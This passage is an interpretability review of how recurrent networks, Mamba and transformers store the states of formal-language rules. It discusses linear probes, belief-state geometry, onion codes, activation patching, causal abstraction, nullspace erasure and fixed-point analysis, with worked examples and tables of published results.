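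On this set, a probe on the third layer of a four-layer Mamba scored 80.4% when the model was trained to predict bracket type and 50.3% when it was trained to predict depth. This difference is expected, because "([" and "[(" are equivalent histories for a model that only has to report depth, so it doesn't need to distinguish them.

### A coarser version of the minimal automaton

The largest of these studies covers about 500 randomly generated regular languages, whose minimal automata have up to 14 states. For each language, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, trained a recurrent network on 1,000 strings, half of them valid, and tried to decode the minimal automaton's state from the hidden vector. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones. Neither kind was very accurate, and both did worse on larger automata.

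Michalenko and colleagues suspected that the networks were storing a coarser automaton, in which some states of the minimal one had merged. They searched for it with a greedy procedure:

1. Try merging every pair of states, and measure the decoding accuracy after each merge.
2. Keep the merge that gives the highest accuracy.
3. Repeat with the remaining states until only two are left.

Coarseness is the number of merges. Merging makes decoding easier even when the merges are arbitrary, because random guessing is right 25% of the time with four equally common states and 50% of the time with two. The baseline therefore merged randomly chosen states. Greedy merging gave higher accuracy than this baseline at the same coarseness and needed fewer merges to reach 90%.

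Many of the merges were easy to interpret. For a language of simple email addresses, an early merge joined two states where the automaton reads any number of letters from a to d, but at different places in the address. For a language of dates, the procedure joined states that represented the same position in the string.

A network that recognises the language perfectly has to distinguish the minimal automaton's states. For example, an @ may follow "ab" but not "ab@cd". Either the networks made errors on such strings, or they stored the distinction in a form that the decoders could not read. Michalenko and colleagues think it more likely that the networks merged the states, and report that even an oversized nonlinear decoder never fitted its training data perfectly.

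Beating the random baseline does not settle this, because the greedy procedure picks the states that the decoder confuses and so should beat random merging whatever causes the confusion. Two other results are better evidence. Networks with different numbers of hidden units gave the same first few merges, which suggests that the pattern is not an accident of one network. The researchers also tested whether merging preserved the rule's transitions. They decoded the original, unmerged state from a hidden vector, applied the rule's transition, merged the result, and compared it with the merged state decoded from the next hidden vector. This test penalises confusing the two parts of an email address when an @ arrives, which is when the difference matters. Accuracy was high after a few merges.

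*On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023) found that the hidden vectors of well-trained networks can be separated by the true automaton's states, and that standard clustering methods find these groups. The coarse automata may therefore reflect incomplete learning, and 1,000 strings is not much for a language with 14 states.

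### Beliefs about a hidden state

For all the rules so far, the history determines the state exactly. In a hidden Markov model, a system moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens, and an observer sees only the tokens. The observer can at best hold a belief, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Beliefs extend the idea of equivalent histories to random processes. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) point out in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* that two histories leading to the same belief give the same probabilities for future tokens.

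With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle (a 2-simplex). Each corner represents certainty about one state. If the rule is exact and its start state is known, the belief is always at a corner.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, describe a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states that tend to persist and three tokens, one favoured by each state. Suppose that at each step the system stays where it is with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other states with probability 0.15. It then emits its own state's token with probability 0.6 and each other token with probability 0.2. Call the states A, B and C and their tokens a, b and c. If the observer starts with no information and sees an a, the belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A b then changes it as follows:

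| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after a | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| After the random move | 0.480 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Times the probability of emitting b | 0.096 | 0.156 | 0.052 |
| Divided by the total, 0.304 | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

The entry 0.480, for example, is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15. Order matters, since the history ba gives (0.513, 0.316, 0.171). Longer histories produce infinitely many beliefs, which form a fractal inside the triangle.

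Only the final division is nonlinear. A recurrent layer with unrestricted token-dependent matrices could store the undivided numbers, and its decoder could do the division. However, these numbers shrink with every token and would eventually become too small for the hardware to represent.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) used linear regression to look for such beliefs, fitting one matrix W and one vector c so that belief ≈ W × activations + c for every history. Riechers and colleagues applied the same test to simple RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs trained to predict the next token. In all of them, a linear map recovered the beliefs with low error, including the fine structure of the fractal. The fit was poor for untrained networks. In LSTMs, the angles between decoded beliefs matched the true angles with an R² of at least 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match.

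They also used two processes that no finite hidden Markov model can generate, but that can still be predicted by tracking a vector of a few numbers with mathematics borrowed from quantum theory. The networks themselves are ordinary, and their activations fitted these vectors much better than they fitted the states of an approximation based on the last three tokens. On one process, the error fell by more than 80% during the first 20 to 40 passes through the training data.

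For Mess3, this is weaker evidence about memory than it seems. With the numbers above, the probability that the next token is a equals 0.26 + 0.22 × (belief in A). The belief is therefore a linear function of the three next-token probabilities, which the network learns to output anyway. The output layer works with logarithms of probabilities, so the match is not exact, but activations that encoded only the next-token probabilities would still show something close to the triangle. The probes also read all layers at once, including the one that feeds the output. A sharper test would use a process in which two beliefs give the same next-token probabilities but different probabilities for later tokens.

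There is less evidence on Mamba. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that the final layer of a Mamba trained on a five-state hidden Markov model forms five clusters, one for each hidden state. Position within a cluster only loosely reflects how uncertain the belief is, as the activations explained 40% of the variation in uncertainty. The paper also reports that an LSTM failed on this kind of task, although LSTMs succeeded on the processes that Riechers and colleagues used.

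### Tokens stored at different scales

The halving update was an artificial example, but small GRUs learn a similar code. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them, with each output fed back as the next input. All the networks solved the task. Those with 48 hidden units repeated 95% of sequences exactly, and those with 128 or more repeated nearly 100%.

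In a network with 64 units, the gates that admit new information closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each symbol entered the hidden state at a smaller scale than the one before. A toy version with two coordinates shows how this can work. Let the symbol a be (1, 0) and b be (0, 1), and let the three positions have scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The string abb becomes

(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.11)

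The largest component of (1, 0.11) corresponds to a, so the network outputs a. It then takes that a as input and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.11). The component for b is now the largest, so the network outputs b. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0, 0.01), so the next output is b again. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because each symbol becomes readable only after the network has peeled off the ones before it.

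A linear probe for the third symbol would have to respond to a difference of 0.01 in coordinates that the first symbol can change by 1. At 64 units, linear probes could not decode the sequence, and neither could a nonlinear probe that predicted all positions at once. A GRU probe succeeded only when it received its own previous answers. This limits what a common check can show. In that check, researchers fit a small nonlinear probe and, if it does no better than the linear probe, conclude that the linear probe has missed nothing. *Refit the Probe* reports such a check, in which the nonlinear probe improved on the linear one by at most 0.75 percentage points at the layers that mattered most.

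To test whether the networks use this code, the researchers tried to edit one or more stored symbols and counted how often the network then repeated the edited sequence correctly. They compared three hypotheses about where a symbol is stored:

| Hidden units | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each neighbouring pair | Scaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
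| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The scaled edit also works in the largest networks, where the gates close sharply and each position has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues think the learned scales can reproduce this pattern too. A successful scaled edit is therefore not enough to identify an onion code, and the other two edits must also fail.

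Small networks probably use scales because they lack the space for a separate direction for each symbol in each position. Thirty symbols in nine positions would need 270 directions, while an onion code needs only 30. Networks of the same size that trained without feeding outputs back learned codes that linear probes could read, so the way a network reads its memory also matters. Onion codes suit retrieval in forward or reverse order, but not jumps to an arbitrary position. The experiments did not include state-space models.

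### Roles and fillers

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) test a more specific hypothesis about how networks store lists. Each item, or filler, has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. The network combines every filler with its role by multiplying each entry of one vector by each entry of the other (the tensor product, written ⊗), and adds up the results:

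E = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

For example, suppose the fillers are the numbers A = 1 and C = 3, the roles are r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (1, 1), and we leave out W and b. The list CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (4, 1), and AC becomes (4, 3). The dot product with (1, −1) gives the first item, which is 3 for CA and 1 for AC, and the dot product with (0, 1) gives the second.

McCoy and colleagues' method, DISCOVER, trains the vectors in this equation to reproduce a network's encodings, then gives the equation's output to the network's decoder in place of the real encoding. The score is the share of lists for which the decoder still produces the entire correct answer.

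They applied it to GRUs that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, training ten networks per task. The researcher has to propose the roles. With roles that combine a letter's position from the left and from the right, the average score was above 99% on all three tasks, and no reversing network scored below 99.98%. For reversal, roles based only on position from the right did nearly as well, but roles based only on position from the left did poorly. When every letter had the same role, the code held no information about order and the approximation failed. The same scheme worked for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant.

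Extra parameters do not explain the successes, because a scheme that defines a letter's role by its two neighbours has 729 roles, compared with 21 for the two-sided positions, and did worse. But a good fit does not prove that a network stores every distinction in the scheme. Two-sided roles can reproduce left-to-right ones exactly, so DISCOVER would succeed with them even if the network did not store positions counted from the right.

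Role-and-filler structure also does not guarantee that a linear probe will work. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show that the dot products in the example above amount to a linear probe, and that suitable vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent. In the toy onion code, the roles are the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. These are multiples of one another, so no dot product can isolate one position, even though the code fits the equation perfectly. On copying and reversing, Zhang and McCoy's approximations of simple RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs kept the decoder's output correct 99.97% of the time on average. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect on the simple RNNs but less accurate at some positions in the GRUs and LSTMs.

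These results describe the hidden state at the end of the list. A network that counts positions from the right must change the role of every stored letter each time it reads a new one, because the letter that was last becomes second-to-last. McCoy and colleagues do not explain how the encoder does this.

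## Intervening on hidden states to test whether they are used

A probe can read parity perfectly from a coordinate that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses a stored state, researchers change that state while the model is running and check whether the outputs change as the rule predicts.

### Interchange interventions

The standard method is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching:

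1. Run the model on one history, the base, and on another, the source.
2. Replace part of the base run's hidden state with the same part of the source run's.
3. Let the model continue on the remaining base symbols.
4. Compare every later output with what the rule gives when its own state changes in the same way.

In the sign-flipping parity model, the base history 10 leaves a hidden state of −1 (odd) and the source history 11 leaves 1 (even). After the swap, the model reads 0, 1 and 1:

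| Symbol read | Hidden state without the swap | Hidden state after the swap | Rule, starting from even |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 1 | even |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | even |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | odd |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | even |

The swapped model agrees with the rule at every step.

Checking only how an intervention affects the current output can be misleading. Suppose a model stores two copies of the parity, (u, v). The decoder reads u, but each new symbol recomputes both copies from v, so that a 0 gives (v, v) and a 1 gives (−v, −v). Reversing the sign of u flips only the current output, while reversing the sign of v flips every later output but not the current one. An experimenter who checked only the current output would wrongly conclude that u carries the state.

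Swapping hidden states between equivalent histories, such as 11 and 0000, is a useful control because it should not change the output. These swaps are not enough on their own. Half of all random pairs have the same parity, so a swap with no effect would give the right output half the time. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) therefore focuses on pairs for which the intervention changes the output.

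### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, the general theory behind these tests, describes both the network and the rule as sets of variables, each computed from earlier ones. For a finite automaton, the variables are the input symbols x_t and the states q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, x_t). An alignment assigns each of these variables to part of the network, for example q_t to one direction in h_t.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines a rule to be an abstraction of a network, under a given alignment, if every interchange intervention on the rule gives the same output as the matching intervention on the network. In practice, researchers try a sample of interventions and report the share for which the outputs match, called interchange intervention accuracy. This tests the overwriting condition from the start of the report, using values that the model itself produces.

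A rule's state may lie along a direction that involves many coordinates. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) handles this by applying an invertible map to the hidden state, swapping some of the new coordinates, and then undoing the map. If the map is a rotation, the swap is

h′ = h_base + P Pᵀ (h_source − h_base)

where the columns of P are perpendicular directions of length one. For a model that stores parity as (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the single direction (1, 1)/√2 swaps both copies at once.

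*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts P by gradient descent until the patched network gives the outputs that the rule predicts. This avoids a brute-force search for the best alignment, but the method can also find directions that the network does not normally use, because any direction that produces the right output satisfies the training objective.

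### Deleting what a probe reads

Other experiments delete the stored state to see whether the model can do without it. The usual method is to take a probe's direction w, scaled to length one, and remove it from the activation:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang tests whether this removes the information. The study covers three rules (parity, S3 and the depth of nested brackets) and five architectures (transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTM and GRU), with four random seeds for each combination of rule and architecture, for a total of 60 models. Each model had four layers of width 128 and was trained on 50,000 strings of 40 symbols.

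The deletion almost never removed the information. In 58 of the 60 models, a newly fitted probe scored within 0.02 of the original, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other two were Mamba models trained on parity, and the score changed substantially in only one of them. So if the model's accuracy falls after a deletion like this, it may just have been using one of several copies, and if its accuracy stays the same, it may have been using a different copy.

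Jiang therefore used iterative nullspace projection:

1. Fit a probe and delete its direction.
2. Fit a new probe to what remains and delete its direction too.
3. Repeat until no linear probe beats guessing, or until 100 of the 128 directions are gone.
4. Run the model with all these directions deleted.

Deleting that much of a vector could damage a model whatever the directions contain, so each result needs a comparison with a random subspace of the same size. The table shows the share of the model's above-chance accuracy lost, with the loss for random subspaces in brackets. For bracket depth, the figures are for 32 deleted directions, because the procedure always reached its limit of 100 on that task and deleting 100 random directions removed 0.31 to 0.64 of above-chance accuracy.

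| Architecture | Parity | S3 | Bracket depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.945 (0.001) | 0.968 (0.039) | 0.829 (0.038) |
| Mamba | 0.464 (0.000) | 0.974 (0.010) | 0.564 (0.032) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.972 (0.000) | 0.981 (0.021) | 0.672 (0.010) |
| LSTM | 0.965 (0.000) | 0.925 (0.000) | 0.571 (0.281) |
| GRU | 0.779 (0.024) | 0.853 (0.028) | 0.726 (0.140) |

On parity and S3, deleting a single direction caused a loss of at most 4.9%, but repeated deletion caused a nearly total loss in most models, which suggests that they relied on the readable state. The exact size of this difference is uncertain because an appendix to the same paper lists single-direction losses on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, well above 4.9%.

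The evidence is clearest for Mamba-2. After the deletions, a new probe recovered parity with 51.7% accuracy and S3 with 18.4%, close to the 50% and 16.7% expected from guessing. In the LSTMs trained on parity, a new probe was still 85.9% accurate after 100 deletions, yet the models had lost almost all their performance. By the paper's own argument, this loss cannot show that the LSTMs relied on the information, because much of it remained.

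The parity and S3 experiments nearly always made their deletions after the last layer, where only a normalization step and the output layer remain. An output layer is usually linear, so it is almost certain to fail once all linearly readable information about the answer is removed. These results therefore show that the output layer uses a linear code for the answer, but they provide little evidence about how the recurrence carries the state from token to token. The bracket experiments deleted directions after earlier layers, so they also changed what later layers could store.

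### The exceptional Mamba model and the limits of linear erasure

One Mamba model trained on parity did not fit the pattern. After 23 deletions, a new probe was only 51.4% accurate, but the model solved the task as well as before.

Since only the normalization and the output layer came after the deletion, they must have recovered the parity from something the probe missed. Normalization is nonlinear, because it divides a vector by a measure of its size, so it could have made a nonlinear code readable. Alternatively, the probe may have missed a faint linear signal because its training penalised large weights. Jiang does not identify the cause and warns against treating the effect as a property of Mamba, since results varied widely between seeds in other models too.

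As this case illustrates, iterative nullspace projection removes only what a linear probe can find. It could, for example, leave the later symbols of an onion code intact. Nonlinear erasure does not fully solve the problem. Jiang cites earlier work that blocked one kind of nonlinear probe and found that the protection did not extend to another kind.

Deletion also puts the model in a state that the rule doesn't have. In the sign-flipping model, deletion sets the hidden state to 0, which represents neither even nor odd, and no later symbol can change it. The model is then certain to fail, so deletion reveals less than a swap would.

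### Layer profiles change with the task

Researchers often plot probe accuracy layer by layer and treat the curve as a signature of the architecture. Jiang found that the same architecture gives different curves on different rules. These are the average probe scores, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Architecture and rule | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, parity | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
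| LSTM, parity | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Transformer, parity | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Mamba, bracket depth | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LSTM, bracket depth | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transformer, bracket depth | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

S3 looks much like parity. Depth may become readable earlier because it is a linear function of the bracket counts, but it is unclear which property of a task produces the difference. Jiang wrote down predictions for three new tasks before training models on them, and none held for both Mamba and the transformer.

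Several layers often tie for the best probe score, so choosing where to intervene by that score is unreliable. On bracket depth, layer 3 was chosen for some Mamba seeds and layer 4 for others. Deleting one direction reduced performance by 12% to 14% at layer 3 and had no effect at layer 4. Averaging these results would therefore suggest a difference between models that only reflects where the experimenter intervened.

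### Fine-tuned pretrained models

Jiang repeated the tests on Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers, and two transformers (Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M), all language models fine-tuned on the same rules. Deleting up to 256 of the 768 directions removed 89% of Mamba-130M's above-chance accuracy on parity and 71% of Pythia-160M's. Deleting random subspaces removed less than 3%. However, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 models tested this way (two architectures, two rules and four seeds), so most of the erasures were incomplete.

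Deleting a probe's direction did the most damage at an earlier layer than the one where the probe was most accurate. On bracket depth, Mamba's probe was most accurate at the last layer (99.0%), but deleting its direction there caused a loss of 0.7%, compared with 46% at layer 20. Pythia-160M's probe was also most accurate at the last layer, but the greatest loss, 30%, came at layer 8 of 12.

An interchange intervention on Mamba gave a clearer positive result. Jiang took two strings with different correct answers at a chosen position and, at the second-to-last layer, copied the vector for that position from one run to the other. This moved the output 97.5% of the way to the other run's output on parity and 98.4% on bracket depth. The copied vector largely determined the answer, even though the last layer still received the original run's vectors at every other position. But the experiment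 measured the output only at the chosen position, and the model with two copies of the parity shows that a vector can determine the current answer without being what the model carries forward.

### Associative recall

Interventions can also show which component puts the information into memory. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) studied this with associative recall. The model reads key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and must give the matching value. For example, the answer after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" is 3. The state of this rule is the table of pairs seen so far, so histories with the same pairs in a different order are equivalent.

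The models had two layers and saw 32 pairs per sequence. For each test, the researchers corrupted the relevant key, which destroyed the model's ability to answer. They then restored the original vector at one position, at the input to the second layer, and checked whether the correct answer came back. In the example, restoring one of three positions would mean the following:

- The key, C: the first layer has not yet moved the information, so the second layer must do the work.
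- The value, 3: the first layer has attached the key to its value, and the second layer will look it up. This two-step mechanism is called induction.
- The query, the final C: the first layer has already retrieved the answer.

The table gives the probability, in per cent, of the correct answer at width 256. Based is a hybrid that alternates short convolutions with simplified attention. BaseConv, H3 and Hyena are other alternatives to the transformer.

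| Architecture | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

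Based and Mamba both do well, but they work differently. In Based, as in the transformer, the value position holds the information that the second layer needs. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the first layer does all of the retrieval, except in the Mamba of width 32, where the second layer does it. To check this, Arora and colleagues trained models with a single layer. Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy, compared with 91.25% with two layers, while the transformer and Based failed.

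These tests replace the whole vector at a position without using a learned map, so the effect cannot be an artifact of one. They show where information has reached, but not which direction in the vector holds it.

### How Mamba forms the association

To see how a single Mamba layer could do both steps, Arora and colleagues changed the span of its short convolution, which normally covers four tokens. Mamba learned the task with a span of two or more, but failed with a span of one or no convolution. A span of two is the shortest that includes the previous token, and in this task the key comes just before its value.

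They then restored the convolution's output at individual positions. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to a meaningful degree, the first layer's convolution had moved the information about the key to the position of the next key. In "C 3 F", the convolution at F also covers C and 3, so one vector can contain both halves of the key-value pair when it enters the recurrent update. The tenth model moved the information in its second layer, to the position of the value.

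In Mamba, the convolution forms the association, and the recurrence stores it and retrieves the answer. An investigator who looked only at the recurrent update would miss how the association forms.

The convolution matters less for some other rules. In *Refit the Probe*, training Mamba without it lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on S3 and 6.8 on parity, but had no significant effect on bracket depth.

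The mechanism can also change with the task. Arora and colleagues designed a version of recall in which a random grammar generates the sequence, and the key and value need not be adjacent. They compare it to reading that John had chicken and Mary had pork, then saying who ate the chicken. With its convolution, Mamba again retrieved the answer in a single layer and matched or beat every other architecture. Without the convolution, Mamba still gave the right answer a probability of 93.4% at width 256, but restoring the value position now rescued most of its performance, because it had learned the two-layer mechanism that transformers use.

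These interventions all changed vectors passed between layers or the output of the convolution, and none overwrote the recurrent state that Mamba carries from one token to the next. A model may also have several circuits for the same behaviour, as the section "Evidence from models trained on natural language and code" describes for Mamba-2.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

A patch can give the right output for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three hidden values and combines them:

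h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The network normally uses only h₃. The first value, h₁, varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second, h₂, is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if something changed it.

If x is −1 for odd and 1 for even, swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an even run into an odd one changes the odd run's hidden vector from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The output becomes 2 − 1 = 1, which is "even". The swap leaves h₃ unchanged and instead uses the difference in h₁ between the two runs to change h₂ from 0 to 1.

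Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a transformer. They tested it on sentences that introduce two people and stop just before naming the one who receives something. For example, if a sentence introduces Mary and John, and John gives away some milk, the right next word is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that would make the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. On the scale below, 0% means no change and 100% means the model gives both names equal probability.

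| Patch | One feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the feed-forward layer, replacing the whole activation had no useful effect. Replacing one direction did, but most of that effect disappeared after removing the part of the direction that is disconnected from the model's output. In the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to, the learned direction kept most of its effect after the same removal, which suggests that the model uses it.

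Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The definition is also hard to apply. In the tiny network, for example, rotating the hidden coordinates can make the illusory direction function as the genuine one, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge.

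Later outputs can help show whether a recurrent model normally uses a patched state. Suppose the tiny network becomes recurrent, with h₁ and h₃ changing sign at every 1. If h₂ resets to 0 at each step, the patched model answers "even" once and then returns to the original parity. If h₂ instead changes sign at every 1 and otherwise stays the same, all later answers are correct for the patched parity. In that case, the dormant coordinate h₂ can also store the parity, although the model never uses it for that on ordinary inputs.

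*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proposes a different check: whether a patched vector resembles the ones the model naturally produces for the intended class. The patched vector (0, 1, −1) fails this check because h₂ is never 1 on a real input.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole vector that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if a vector is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

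Distributed alignment search usually trains with a loss that keeps falling as the intervention's effect grows, so it tends to select directions that have a larger effect than the whole vector. In one small language model judging movie reviews, replacing only the part of the final vector along a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire vector. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole vector, most of the excess disappeared.

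Their experiments used transformers, but the comparison is just as easy to make in a recurrent model. A direction's exaggerated effect doesn't always show up in accuracy, because if replacing the whole state already gives the right answer, intervening on that direction can only give the same accuracy.

### Unrestricted maps can align almost anything

Another objection concerns the map between the network and the rule. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, a network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for that task. The proof mainly assumes that every layer's activations preserve the whole input and that, for each output, every layer has some activation that can produce it. It also requires a countable set of possible inputs and enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match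 the algorithm's variables.

For example, the halving update from the previous section stores the history 1011 as the binary number 0.1101, with the latest digit first. An invertible map can turn this number into two variables, the parity of all the digits and a list of every digit except the latest. If we change the parity from odd to even and undo the map, the latest digit must flip because the others are fixed. The result is 0.0101, or 0.3125 in decimal, which is the hidden state for 1010.

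After the intervention, a decoder that adds the digits modulo 2 will give the right answer at every later step, as long as the digits fit in the hidden state. The intervention succeeds completely even though the update only stores the input, because the map computed the parity and determined which digit to change.

Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. They trained flexible nonlinear maps to align Pythia models with a simple algorithm for the same name-prediction task. Interchange intervention accuracy was close to 100% even for models with random weights. With linear maps, it approached 100% only in the fully trained model. But linear maps can mislead too, since their interchange intervention accuracy was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

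The theorem does not cover the sign-flipping model, because its state keeps only the parity of the input and no map could recover anything else from it. The theorem is more likely to apply to larger trained networks, because a state with 100 coordinates can easily give each short history its own vector.

### Restrictions on the state map

Each of these objections depends on having some freedom in choosing the map or intervention. For a recurrent model, five restrictions remove most of that freedom.

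The family of maps should be simple and chosen in advance. The usual choice, a rotation with few swapped directions, excludes the digit-flipping map above. The maps need not be linear, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites onion codes as a counterexample to the assumption of linearity. Csordás and colleagues edited those codes using a specific formula for each symbol's scale. Such a specific formula is acceptable because it leaves the map little capacity to compute the rule itself. Fitting the same family of maps to an untrained network shows how much of that capacity remains.

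An alignment should use the same map at every step, because one that needs a different map for each position could be a list of memorised cases. It should also be tested on strings that are longer than those used to fit the map and that include unfamiliar combinations of symbols. Sutter and colleagues found that a nonlinear map had low accuracy on names absent from its training data. These requirements are not enough on their own, because the digit-flipping map works at every length that the available precision allows.

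A useful control for each patch is to replace the whole state at the same place. If replacing the whole state has no effect but patching part of it does, the patch may be acting through a dormant pathway. This comparison also exposes effects that the training objective has exaggerated. In a recurrent model, the whole state also has to follow the rule at later steps, so the comparison should cover those steps.

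A patched hidden state should be close to states the model reaches when it reads real histories that lead to the intended state of the rule. A state far from all of these can activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs never activate.

Swapping the aligned part of the hidden state between equivalent histories should leave the outputs unchanged, even if the histories have different lengths or contain different symbols. Swapping it between non-equivalent histories should make every later output follow the source's state. Both tests are needed, because the first detects maps that carry extra information about the history and the second detects patches that change only the current answer.

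## How a discrete state persists in a continuous vector, and how it drifts

An intervention can show that a model uses a stored state without showing how long that state will last. Rounding and imprecisely learned weights add small errors to the hidden state at every step. Over a long string, the model follows the rule only if its updates remove these errors or the errors stay too small to matter. This depends on how each update changes the distance between nearby hidden states.

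### Fixed points and their stability

A fixed point is a hidden state that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays the same. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, find fixed points by treating the hidden state as an unknown and searching for values that the network barely moves. Their networks ran in continuous time. For networks that move in steps, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) uses the squared distance between a hidden state and its update:

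q(h) = ‖h − F(h, 0)‖² / N

Here N is the number of hidden units, and the 0 stands for an input of zero. The analysis has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on its task and sample hidden states that it visits.
2. Starting from each sample, adjust h by gradient descent to reduce q, without changing the weights or the input.
3. Keep the points where q is zero or almost zero.
4. Compute the Jacobian of the update at each of these points, and find its eigenvalues.

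A small error e becomes roughly Je after one step, where J is the Jacobian. Along an eigenvector, each step multiplies the error by the eigenvalue λ, so the error shrinks if |λ| < 1, grows if |λ| > 1, and stays the same size if |λ| = 1. If every eigenvalue has size below 1, the fixed point is an attractor, and nearby states move towards it. A saddle attracts states along some directions and repels them along others.

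Minimizing q finds both attractors and saddles, whereas running a network for long enough will often reveal its attractors but not its saddles, because the state moves away from saddles. The search can also stop at a slow point, where q is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak analyse slow points too, because the state may stay near one for as long as the task lasts.

A network with one hidden number and the update h_t = tanh(2h_{t-1}) has fixed points at 0 and about ±0.9575. The update's derivative is 2 at 0 and about 0.17 at the other two points, so 0 repels nearby states and the others attract them. Starting from 0.86, the hidden state goes to 0.938, 0.954 and 0.957. The network stores one bit, the sign of h, and small errors in h shrink with each update.

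### Attractors as the states of a rule

Sussillo and Barak applied their method to a network with 1,000 units that stored three bits. Each of its three inputs was usually 0 but sometimes sent a pulse of 1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. From 600 starting points, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each state of the rule. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and the last two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

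The saddles mattered for switching between attractors, though nobody had designed the network to have this layout. When the researchers gradually increased the strength of one pulse from 0 to 1, the hidden state came closer to a saddle, then passed it and settled at a different attractor.

Separate attractors protect a state from noise better than a continuous line of fixed points does. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) explains that separate attractors keep erasing noise in every direction. A line of fixed points erases only the noise that pushes the state off the line, so the state can still drift along it.

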